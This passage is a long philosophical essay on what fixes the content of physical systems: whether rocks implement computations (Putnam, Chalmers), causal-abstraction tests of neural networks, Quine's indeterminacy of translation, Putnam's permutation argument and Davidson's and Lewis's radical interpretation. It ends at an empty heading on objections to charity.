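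Shannon's results make the difficulty worse, because they show that mutual information does not measure how much work it takes to extract an answer. Suppose someone encrypts a gigabyte of footage with a random 128-bit key and destroys the key. Shannon proved that uncertainty about the message, given the ciphertext, cannot exceed uncertainty about the key. The disk has therefore lost at most 128 bits of mutual information with the scene, out of perhaps billions, yet with a good cipher nobody could recover a single frame in practice.

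Flint's later post *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* tries defining knowledge by its effect on what something does. Suppose a go-kart's computer plans for each bend as the kart approaches. If someone could freeze the world and replace a right turn with a left turn at the last moment, the kart would take the left turn worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. A second kart, which drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself, would do equally well either way. Adding a recorder that saves everything the second kart's sensors detect wouldn't change how it drives, so by this definition the recorder adds no knowledge.

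Flint rejects this definition too, using the example of a crew who draw an accurate map of a coast before their ship sinks with them and the map aboard. Nobody ever acts on the map, but it seems strange to deny that it contained knowledge. A commenter on the post replies that the same could be said of the go-kart's recorder, since someone could retrieve it. The commenter argues that the difference is how much computation a person needs before the contents can guide a decision. By that standard, 10,000 hours of video from ships contain knowledge of the coastline, but to a lesser degree than a chart does.

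The best answer for the raw footage seems to be that it contains information about what the camera filmed, and that how far this counts as knowledge depends on who has it and what they want to know. Anyone can tell from the footage in a minute whether it was raining at noon, but working out the shape of a coast from it might take months. This answer remains vague until someone specifies how much work a decoder may do before the result comes more from the decoder than from the disk.

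Chris Leong, commenting on Flint's first post, says that whether storage contains knowledge depends on the "interpretative frames" around it, and so on its readers. Flint asks in reply whether there is no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact designed so that any intelligent species could decode it. There is a difference, and it need not conflict with Leong's view. A great many possible readers could use the artefact, partly because of how its makers arranged it.

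### What kind of fact a file is

An investigator who recovers a deleted photograph will say that it was on the disk all along, though the operating system had marked the same blocks as free space. Both are right, because the operating system treats data as a file only if it has a directory entry, while the investigator counts any data that decodes as a picture. Once someone has chosen a criterion, the charge on the disk determines whether the file is there.

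The missing element cannot be just the particular program that reads the disk, because a program can be wrong. When Notepad displayed Chinese characters, users called it a bug and went on believing that the file contained an English sentence, because they had a standard outside the program, such as what the writer had typed. Polyglots might suggest that the program does decide, since the same signed bytes are displayed as a request for one sum in a PDF reader and for another in an image viewer. But Koch and colleagues also rely on an outside standard to identify polyglots. They require both readings to conform to published formats, so they exclude a file whose hidden part makes sense only to another piece of the same malicious software.

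Conventions cannot put a photograph on a blank disk. If a published format used a row of zeros to stand for the *Mona Lisa*, the interpretation would be trivial because the format itself would contain the picture. It seems that a community's conventions determine which decoders count, and the disk then determines what those decoders produce. On this view, a file is a relation between the disk and a set of decoders, but people can still be mistaken about whether it exists.

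A rule that decoders must be short and fixed in advance would exclude the *Mona Lisa* format, but it handles the one-time pad badly. The genuine key, VYG, is as long as the message, and so is UKT, which someone might invent afterwards to "find" DOG in the ciphertext XYZ. Only VYG would still have worked if the sender had written a different message. If the sender had written COT instead of CAT, the ciphertext would have been XMZ, which VYG decodes correctly and UKT turns into DCG. Whoever invented UKT could invent a new key for XMZ, but only after deciding what message they wanted to find. Nobody can tell which key is genuine from the letters XYZ alone, because that depends on how the sender produced them and what the sender would have produced from a different message. A similar test can be used against the claim that any object implements any program.

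## Whether a rock runs a program

People say that a laptop is running a word processor and that the rock beside it is running nothing. The first claim depends on an interpretation map from the laptop's changing voltages to the program's steps. Philosophers say that a system *implements* a computation when such a map exists and meets the right conditions. If those conditions are too loose, the rock also counts as running the word processor.

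### One circuit that computes AND and OR

A logic gate is one of the simplest things people describe as computing. Here is the complete behaviour of a gate with two input wires, in voltages rather than symbols.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

Suppose a logic gate outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes AND. If low stands for 1 and high for 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. Engineers use both conventions, which they call positive and negative logic.

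Relabelling the voltages can't make the gate compute every function, however. If each of the three wires can be labelled separately, there are eight possible labellings, and each gives a different one of the sixteen functions of two bits. "Exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, is not among those eight. Its outputs are two 1s and two 0s, while this gate's output is high in one row and low in three, and no labelling can make that split even. So the gate's physical behaviour rules out half of the sixteen functions, but it doesn't determine a single one.

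### Putnam's theorem

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are computational states, a view now known as *computational functionalism*. On this view, anything that implements the right computation has a mind, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued against his own proposal, claiming that every ordinary object implements every computation of a certain kind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs this argument and then tries to refute it.

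The computations in question are *finite-state automata*. Such an automaton has a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. He needs three premises:

- *No repetition*: an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason is that radiation from natural clocks constantly reaches it.
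- *Continuity*: physical quantities change without jumps. This plays a minor part, in the argument that each stage of the object's history causes the next.
- *Implementation*: an object implements an automaton if some map from its physical states to the automaton's states makes the two series of transitions match, with each physical state causing the next. Putnam does not state this condition outright, but his argument relies on something like it.

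The argument then takes four steps.

1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and divide the period into seven minutes.
2. Let s₁ be the set of all the total physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. No state belongs to two sets, because no state recurs.
3. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
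4. Map a to A and b to B. The rock passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, so its history reads ABABABA.

There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to assign two letters to seven minutes, and nothing favours this history over the others. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) gives a similar example, in which eight successive states spell 10101010 under one grouping and 11110000 under another. With more letters, the method works for any automaton that takes no input. Newman had earlier used the same freedom to choose groupings in an argument against Russell.

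John Searle gave a looser version in 1990. He said that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that observers assign computation to things and that it is not part of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, Ian Hinckfuss had asked, before either argument appeared, whether the water in a pail might by chance carry out a human program for a moment. Hinckfuss and Searle rely on the huge number of events in a pail or a wall, whereas Putnam's construction needs only something that keeps changing.

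A natural response is that a is not a real state of the rock, since it groups together the rock's first and third minutes, which may have nothing in common. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defends a rule that a map may group physical states only if they are physically similar. Chalmers does not rely on such a rule, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings.

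### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's map covers only what actually happened. An automaton's table consists of rules, which also apply to cases that never arise.

If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have been slightly cooler, and it might have entered a state that belongs to neither a nor b. So the rock went from a to b this time, but not reliably. Putnam argued that being in a determines that the rock will next be in b, but his argument uses information about everything that will affect the rock during the next minute. Chalmers replies that this is no more interesting than saying that if we fix the rock's next state, its next state is fixed.

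An automaton may also have states that never come up on a given run. If C is such a state and the automaton's table sends it to D, then a rock that runs the automaton must have a physical state corresponding to C, and from that state it would have to go on to the one corresponding to D. Putnam's construction does not assign any physical state to C.

Chalmers therefore strengthens the third premise. He requires that, for every transition from P to Q in the table, if the object were in any state that maps to P, that state would cause it to enter a state that maps to Q, no matter how it had reached the first state. This resembles the test that separated the real key to the ciphertext XYZ from the invented one.

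### A clock with a dial

Chalmers then shows that Putnam's argument can survive this change with a small repair. Suppose that an object contains a clock, meaning a part that goes through a long series of states reliably, whatever happens around it. Suppose that it also contains a dial, a part that stays in whichever of its many positions it starts in. Take an automaton with five states and the rules A → B, B → A, C → D, D → E and E → E. The following map works:

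| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A | B |
| **Dial at 2** | C | D | E | E |

The dial is at 1, so the object goes through A, B, A, B. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone through C, D, E, E. Every rule now holds for what would have happened as well as for what did, as long as the clock keeps running past the last column. The same method works for any automaton without input. Dials and clocks are also common. A scratch on a rock could serve as a dial, and Chalmers suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock.

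He concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. From any starting state, such an automaton can follow only one path, which eventually loops. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could follow such a path too. A person, by contrast, would have acted differently if the world had gone differently.

Inputs make the task harder, because the next state must be right for every possible input. Putnam admitted that a rock does not have the inputs and outputs of a word processor. He claimed only that anything with the right outputs for its inputs implements *every* automaton that produces those outputs from those inputs. If he is right, a machine that simply prints 0 whatever number it receives also implements an automaton that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case, even though that automaton goes through many more internal steps.

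Putnam's construction again fails for inputs that never arrived, and Chalmers again repairs it, this time by adding a dial and a memory that records every input to the first machine. Each series of inputs then leaves the machine in a different physical state, so someone can map that state to whatever state the prime-tester would have reached after the same series. All the rules hold, so the machine that only prints 0 also tests for primes. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind. If minds depended on such automata, two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial in their pocket.

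### States with separate parts

All these maps treat the state of a whole system as a single item, but the states of real computers and brains have parts that affect one another. Chalmers therefore turns to *combinatorial-state automata*, in which each state is a list of components and each component has its own rule. The Game of Life is an example, with one component for each cell. To implement a Life grid of a million cells, an object must have a separate region for each cell. Each region must respond to its eight neighbours as the rules of Life require, whatever combination of states the regions are in.

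An input memory helps here only if every part of the object records the previous state of every other part. In an automaton with three components, each part must then store three times as much at every step. After 100 steps, each part would be 3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large, so no real object could work this way for long. The table shows what an object needs to implement each kind of automaton, under Putnam's conditions in the first row and Chalmers's in the rest.

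| Computation | What the object needs |
|---|---|
| No input, actual history only | Never to repeat a physical state |
| No input, all rules | A clock and a dial |
| Inputs and outputs, undivided states | The right outputs, an input memory and a dial |
| States with separate parts | The right causal links between the parts, or parts that grow enormously at every step |

The ever-growing system still meets Chalmers's definition, though he thinks it should not count. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but leaves open how to state this exactly. He also worries that his requirement of separate regions may be too strict, because computers with virtual memory keep moving data, so a component of a program may have no fixed location.

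Another objection concerns the appeal to what would have happened on other inputs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full claim and defends the weaker one that, over a finite period, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton running a program, meaning the series of states the automaton actually passes through. Chalmers thinks a trace is not enough, but if conscious experience depends on computation, his reply has the odd consequence that blocking a connection in a part of a computer that stays idle throughout a run could remove an experience. Everything that happens is the same as before, yet the computer no longer meets the conditions for running the program, because it would have gone wrong on other inputs. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that such a change could hardly remove an experience. Chalmers says the argument needs separate treatment.

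Maudlin's argument is strong against theories that base experience on computation, but weaker as an objection to Chalmers's account of computation itself. If the 7 key on a calculator breaks while someone is adding 2 and 2, the answer is still 4, but the calculator can no longer add numbers that contain a 7. Which program it implements depends partly on what it would do if someone pressed 7.

### Two computations at once

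Even under strict conditions, a device can be read as performing more than one computation. For example, a device might have wires that can each be low, middle or high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case. If only high counts as 1, the device computes AND, because the output is high only when both inputs are. If both middle and high count as 1, it computes OR, because the output is low only when both inputs are. Both maps hold for all nine combinations of inputs, not just for one particular run.

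Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to implement different complex automata simultaneously. If implementing a suitable automaton is enough for having a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that a future computer running two complex AI programs might have two minds, and he suggests ascribing a mind to a system together with an automaton rather than to the system alone. This proposal is harder to accept for brains, since people seem to have one mind each, and the second automaton might use exactly the same neurons as the first.

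### Other ways to restrict the map

Several philosophers have proposed conditions that, unlike Chalmers's, do not require separate parts. Jack Copeland objects to maps constructed after the fact. In his view, someone who wants to show that a rock computes must first choose physical states and fix the map, then use the automaton to predict what the rock will do next. But in Putnam's construction, the theorist needs the rock's whole history before drawing up the map.

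Anderson and Piccinini require that a physical state carry no more information about the course of a computation than the symbol it stands for. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a rock warms in the sun one degree at a time, and someone maps its successive temperatures to 0, 1, 0, 1. The rock fails the test because its temperature shows whether a 0 is the first or the second, which the symbol 0 does not. The clock with a dial seems to fail for the same reason.

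On the *semantic* account, a system computes only if it manipulates representations. This could settle what the three-level device does, if something determines that its middle voltage represents "true". But a computer can shuffle strings of letters that stand for nothing, and the mathematical theory of computation does not require symbols to have meanings. The account also needs an independent theory of representation, because Putnam's problem comes back if anything can represent whatever an observer likes.

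The *mechanistic* account replaces meanings with functions. On this account, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing certain states according to rules, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. The rules must ignore most physical details, so that devices made of different materials could follow them. A rock's parts have no such functions, so it does not compute. This account also explains errors. If a broken calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, a purely causal account seems to imply that it has correctly computed some other function, while a mechanist can say that it failed to perform its function of adding. But the mechanistic account relies on more than the present physical facts, because a part's function usually depends on why people built it or how it evolved. The account also does not clearly settle whether a device computes AND or OR, since the device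 might have been made for users of both conventions.

According to Michael Rescorla's *descriptivism* (2014), a system implements a computational model if the model describes it accurately, meaning that the system reliably moves from state to state as the model's instructions specify. Rescorla denies that one general condition, such as having the right causal structure, covers all models. Some models mention only structure, but others describe operations on numbers, and a system implements one of those only if its states represent numbers. Descriptivism fits scientific practice well but helps less with the hardest cases. The three-level device can be described as an AND gate or as an OR gate, and a theorist who thinks the first description is accurate has no reason to call the second inaccurate.

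Aaronson's test measures how much of the computation the map does. Someone might claim that a waterfall plays chess because some map turns the motion of its water into good moves. The test compares a program that chooses moves by looking at the waterfall and applying the map with the best program that never looks at it. If the second needs about as much time and memory as the first, the waterfall contributes nothing and the map does the computation. A laptop running a chess program passes, because reading a move off the screen takes far less computation than finding one. This is the best general test for large computations, and it makes the earlier objection to trivial interpretations precise. It is less useful for small ones, because working out AND for two bits takes no longer without a gate than with one, and the maps for AND and OR are equally simple.

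### Whether the surroundings can decide

If several simple maps fit a device equally well, perhaps its surroundings determine which one applies. This view is called *computational externalism*. Suppose the output of the three-level device goes to a lamp. It seems natural to say that the device computes AND if the lamp lights only at high voltage, and OR if it lights at any voltage above low. Similarly, muscles respond to only some features of the signals from a brain.

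Hemmo and Shenker argue that this only moves the problem, because the lamp also has many physical features. Its filament might glow only at high voltage, while its base also warms slightly at middle voltage. The device is then an AND gate if the output is read from the glow, but an OR gate if it is read from the warmth. Nothing in the lamp or the device justifies choosing one feature over the other. A camera that detects the glow would also have many features, so adding more equipment leads to an endless regress. If the theorist stops the regress by declaring that only certain inputs and outputs count, then by Putnam's second result anything with the right outward behaviour has the right computation. Functionalism then becomes behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists only in being disposed to behave in certain ways.

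Their own solution is to identify each type of mental state with a type of physical state of the brain. For example, one of the many physical features a brain has at a given moment is identical to the experience of seeing a lamp glow. This stops the regress because the identity does not depend on a further observer. The drawbacks are that computation no longer explains why a brain has a mind, and that nothing without the same physical features could share its mental states.

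An externalist can reply that we can explain lamps and laptops without ending the regress. Hemmo and Shenker agree that it is an objective physical fact which feature of a system a measuring device responds to. The same system may therefore compute AND relative to a filament and OR relative to a base, much as a pattern of charge is a file relative to certain decoders. This answer works well for artefacts but poorly for minds, since whether someone is in pain presumably does not depend on what they are connected to.

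A functionalist might also question the proposed solution. Hemmo and Shenker describe a physical feature as a way of grouping a system's exact states, and hold that all such groupings are equally real. If a grouping can be identical with an experience without further explanation, it is hard to see why one of the computations could not also be identical with one.

### The same problem in neural networks

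Researchers who study artificial neural networks can inspect every number inside a network, but they still disagree about which algorithm it uses. Many rely on *causal abstraction*, which turns Chalmers's question about what a system would have done into an experiment. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks whether the first pair match, stores the result, and then compares it with the result for the second pair. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers run it on an input where both pairs match, so it outputs "yes". They then replace the part of its internal state that supposedly stores the first result with the same part from a run in which the first pair differ. If the network uses the algorithm, its output should change to "no".

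The answer may be spread across many artificial neurons. Researchers therefore pass the network's internal numbers through a reversible *alignment map*, swap some of the results, and run the map backwards. They usually allow only linear maps, which for this purpose amount to rotating or reflecting the space of internal states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that a network matches any given algorithm for a task, under some alignment map, if five assumptions hold:

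1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some internal state would produce it.
4. The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result closely resembles Putnam's claim about automata with inputs and outputs. The fifth assumption ensures that the network has the right outward behaviour. The second serves the same purpose as Chalmers's input memory, because it means every internal state preserves which input the network received. The third ensures that, after a swap, the map can always assign an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

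Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps, and scored them by how often the network's output after a swap matched the algorithm's on new test cases. On the matching task, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer of a small trained network than in the earlier layers, which might suggest that the algorithm's stored answers sit in the earlier layers. With flexible maps, this difference disappeared. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random settings. Scores for one algorithm, which copies the first item, stayed near 50% under every map. Further experiments suggested that the flexible map was too small to handle it.

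A second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with words like "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Only the two larger models learned the task in training. Yet with a flexible map, models of every size scored 100% before any training. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model.

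A random network cannot identify who received the mango or the book, so the flexible map must have learned to make that identification itself, as in Aaronson's waterfall example. These tests go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that perform the task. The theorem itself shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme case of overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

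They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. The same difficulty had already arisen for *probes*, small models trained to read a particular variable, and sometimes a supposed belief, from a network's internal state. Researchers have tried penalising long descriptions of a probe, or checking how well it can learn arbitrary answers. A comparison with random networks seems useful here too. On the language task, linear maps did worse when the model had learned nothing, so their success with the trained model is evidence about that model. But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some of it in other ways.

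### Computation and consciousness

Chalmers calls a theory of implementation the easy half of a computational theory of mind. The hard half is showing that minds arise from the kind of causal organisation that a computation describes. This claim would imply that rocks have minds if every rock ran every program. It avoids that absurdity if only a few systems run complex programs, but it still needs an argument.

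Alexander Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in his own name, thinks no such argument can succeed. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), he claims that computers could simulate consciousness, but that running a program could never make them conscious. He accepts that a transistor may settle at a stable voltage without anyone's help. But he argues that treating 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts as the same symbol requires a *mapmaker*, his term for a conscious being who assigns physical states to a finite alphabet. The mapmaker needs concepts to do this, and Lerchner holds that concepts come from experience. He concludes that consciousness must exist before any computation can, so computation cannot produce it. He allows that a machine might be conscious because of what it is physically made of and how that works.

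One of his examples is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the map, the series can be read as a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. The device resembles Putnam's rock because it takes no input and follows a single path. Chalmers's conditions exclude most such readings of a system with many interacting parts. They still allow a change of labels, but this is not a problem for functionalists, because their theory concerns causal organisation and not the names of symbols. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, likewise holds that describing a system as computing a function describes a real property of the system, its causal organisation.

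Grouping 2.0 volts with 2.1 does not always need a mapmaker either. If the next transistor responds in the same way to both, they have the same effect on the rest of the circuit whether or not anyone is watching. The three-level device supports Lerchner better, because its physical facts fit two groupings. But this does not show that a conscious being must choose one, since the device might implement both. The premise that concepts require experience is also doubtful. Lerchner says that a program which sorts images by colour has no concept of red because it has never experienced red. A functionalist thinks that the right kind of processing could be enough for both the concept and the experience, and will not grant the premise without a separate argument.

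*Computation Enables Action*, a response on the forum LessWrong, credits the paper with some clarifying concepts but finds it absurd to think a conscious AI is impossible, because there is nothing magical about brains. This objection misses part of Lerchner's position. He too thinks that consciousness is physical and that an artificial system might have it, and denies only that running a program could make the system conscious.

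To support this, Lerchner points out that a graphics chip simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose. But a computer simulating a pocket calculator really does add numbers. A simulation of a mind would be conscious if experience is like addition in this respect, but might not be if experience is like glucose. We can use theories of implementation to work out which programs a machine runs, but not whether experience is more like addition or glucose.

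## What a stranger's word refers to

Chalmers answered Putnam by asking what a rock would have done in other circumstances. A linguist can ask the same about a stranger by testing which sentences the stranger would agree to. Quine (1960) argued in *Word and Object* that these answers do not settle what the stranger's words refer to, even if the linguist knows what the stranger would say in every possible situation.

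### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Quine imagines a linguist working without an interpreter among people whose language is unknown to outsiders. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess.

To test the guess, the linguist has to recognise "yes" and "no". Gestures are unreliable, because a nod does not mean the same thing everywhere. Suppose people answer questions with "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist repeats the speakers' own remarks back to them and takes their usual reply to mean "yes". The linguist can then ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note the answers.

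Quine defines the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence as a pair of sets, the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree with it and those that would prompt the speaker to disagree. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light that reaches the eye over a short period. He uses patterns of light rather than objects such as rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

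Even if "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning as one-word sentences, the word "gavagai" may not refer to rabbits. It might refer to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its parts and its present stage, and anyone who points to one points to all of them.

The linguist cannot separate these readings by pointing to the nose, then to the tail, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. The nose and the tail belong to one rabbit but are two different parts, so the answer depends both on what "gavagai" means and on what the local phrase translated as "is the same as" means. The linguist has to decide how to translate that phrase before asking, and each reading of "gavagai" can be paired with a reading of the phrase that fits the answer.

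| "Gavagai" | The phrase taken for "is the same as" | The phrase taken for "there is one" |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | is the same as | there is one |
| Undetached rabbit part | is part of the same animal as | there are parts of one animal |
| Rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | there are stages of one animal |

The speaker gives the same answers whichever row the linguist adopts. Quine concluded that rival manuals for translating a language could contradict one another and still all fit everything its speakers are disposed to say. This *indeterminacy of translation* goes further than ordinary underdetermination, because Quine also denied that there is a hidden fact about which manual is right.

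In practice a linguist will write "rabbit". According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine held that there is no objective basis for this choice. He thought linguists bring to the evidence an unspoken maxim that a short word probably stands for a lasting thing that moves as a whole against its background. Four-month-old infants seem to use much the same rule to pick out objects.

Williams (2005) notes in *The Inscrutability of Reference* that Quine never proved that his adjustments to the translation of other words would work for every sentence. The philosopher Gareth Evans challenged Quine on this point in 1975 by asking what "white" applies to if "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts. If "white" applies to white things, the white foot of a brown rabbit counts as a "white rabbit", because it is a white rabbit part. If "white" applies only to parts of white rabbits, it cannot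 describe a white house. If it applies to any part of any white thing, the brown rabbit's foot counts again, since the foot is itself a white thing. Jerry Fodor added that an ear still on a rabbit would be an undetached part of both a rabbit and an ear, so "something is both a rabbit and an ear" would be true.

A defender of Quine can make further adjustments, for example by letting "white" apply to different things depending on the noun beside it. Williams works out detailed schemes of this kind for a fragment of English. Rabbit stages cause less trouble than rabbit parts, because a present stage can count as something that "was running" if an earlier stage of the same animal ran. Such schemes may well save the rival readings, but they complicate the translation manual. A linguist who values simplicity then has a reason to prefer "rabbit", though Quine could reply that this shows only which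 manual is easier to use.

### Putnam's permutation

Putnam's rival interpretations in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) need much less ingenuity. In a world that contains only a cat called Nana, a mat and a cherry, we can build one by swapping the three things, so that the cherry takes Nana's place, Nana takes the mat's, and the mat takes the cherry's. We then change the predicates to match.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
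|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | Nana | the cherry |
| "the mat" | the mat | Nana |
| "the cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "is a cat" | applies to Nana | applies to the cherry |
| "is red" | applies to the cherry | applies to the mat |
| "is on" | holds from Nana to the mat | holds from the cherry to Nana |

"Nana is on the mat" is true on the usual interpretation. It is also true on the permuted interpretation, where "Nana" refers to the cherry, "the mat" refers to Nana, and "is on" relates the cherry to Nana. "The cherry is on the mat" is false on both interpretations. On the permuted one, "the cherry" refers to the mat, and "is on" does not relate the mat to Nana.

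The general proof is short. Let π be the permutation, let F be the set of things a predicate applies to, and let π[F] be the set that results from applying π to each of them. Since π never sends two things to the same place,

π(a) ∈ π[F] exactly when a ∈ F.

Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values. So do sentences built from them with "not", "and" and "or", because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. Sentences with "everything" and "something" also keep their truth values, because π only reorders the domain. Three things can be ordered in six ways, so this small language has six interpretations, five of them unintended.

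Asking what would have happened helped with the rock, but it does not help here. The permuted "is on" relates the cherry to Nana exactly when Nana is on the mat, so if Nana jumps off, "Nana is on the mat" becomes false on both interpretations.

Putnam did not accept that reference is so indeterminate. According to PhilPapers' summary *the model theoretic argument*, he used the result to argue that "metaphysical realism" leads to absurdity. Roughly, metaphysical realists hold that the world is a certain way whatever we think, so even an ideal theory could be false. But the ideal theory cannot be false if almost any large enough world can make almost any consistent theory true under some interpretation, and nothing rules that interpretation out. Newman had used similar reasoning against Russell.

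Many philosophers answer that "Nana" refers to Nana because Nana, and not a cherry, causes people to use the name. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory", because "causes" is another word, and a permuted interpretation can also make every sentence about causes true. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) objects that Putnam mistakes the proposal. It was that causation itself ties words to things, but Putnam discusses only whether a sentence about causation comes out true.

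The objection seems right, although a questioner can always keep asking what fixes the reference of the words in the latest answer. Lewis concedes this, but denies that winning a debate this way makes the questioner right. If he is correct, something other than our own descriptions helps to fix reference, and philosophers still have to find out what it is.

### Solving for belief and meaning together

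Donald Davidson took up the linguist's problem from *Word and Object* under the name *radical interpretation*. An interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. Someone who says "Gavagai" as a rabbit passes may mean "rabbit" and see that it is one, or may mean "cat" and have mistaken the rabbit for a cat. Some belief would explain the remark under any meaning the interpreter suggests.

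This problem resembles working out reflectance from luminance, where one measurement has to determine two unknowns. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that an interpreter cannot know the speaker's beliefs in detail at the start, and so must work out beliefs and meanings together. He compares this with decision theory, in which a person's choice depends both on what they want and on how likely they think each outcome is.

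The principle of charity allows the interpreter to begin. In outline, the method has four steps.

1. Record which sentences people hold true, and what is going on around them at the time.
2. Assume that they are mostly right about what is in plain view. If they hold "Gavagai" true when rabbits are near, suppose that it is true when, and only when, a rabbit is near.
3. Look for a finite set of rules about words that gives the right conditions for these sentences and also covers new ones.
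4. Where the rules make a speaker wrong, either change the rules or accept that the speaker has made a mistake.

Davidson's example of the last step uses two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails past, and a friend calls it a handsome yawl. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view of the masts, they probably use "yawl" for ketches, but if the boat is far off, they have probably mistaken it for a yawl.

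Without charity, no remark could count against any translation, because the interpreter could always attribute a false belief to the speaker. Davidson also argued that mistakes need a background of true beliefs. Someone who mistakes a rabbit for a cat must know a good deal about cats, or there would be no reason to say that the belief is about cats.

Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959, when he proposed that a name refers to whatever makes the most of a speaker's statements true. In his example, a man says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died on the Ides of March, overused a Latin construction and married Boadicea. Four of these statements are true of Julius Caesar and only one is true of Boadicea's actual husband, so the man's "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar. Quine cites Wilson and applies the idea to logic. If a translation has people accepting "p and not p", it is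 more likely to be a bad translation than a discovery about how they think. The Spanish sentence *No hay nada* contains two negatives when translated word for word, but nobody concludes that Spaniards reject the law of double negation.

### Karl and all the physical facts

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more evidence. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl: his particles, his movements, the light and sound that reach him, his whole history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The task is to work out what Karl believes and desires, and what his sentences mean. Lewis is not asking how anyone could discover these things in practice. He asks how far the physical facts determine them, and by what rules. He proposes six:

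- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his life so far.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves.
- *Truthfulness*: he tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects others to do the same. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it unless there is a lion.
- *Generativity*: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
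- *Manifestation*: what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires are the same whether Karl states them in his language or we state them in ours.

Davidson's method starts from the sentences Karl holds true. Lewis thinks this relies too heavily on speech. He would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour and evidence, treating speech as one more kind of movement, and only then find meanings for Karl's sentences. If Karl runs from lions, that is evidence about his beliefs even if he says nothing. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983), Lewis admits that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not the only one of his kind.

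Lewis accepts two kinds of indeterminacy. The first, which Quine described, arises because the conditions under which whole sentences are true do not settle what their parts mean. The second arises when no interpretation fits all the rules perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and different compromises are equally good. But he refuses to believe that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that his six rules allowed this, he would conclude that there must be a seventh. He calls this belief his creed, and no example could refute it. It gives us a reason to keep looking for rules, but not to expect that we will find enough of them.

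### Objections to charity

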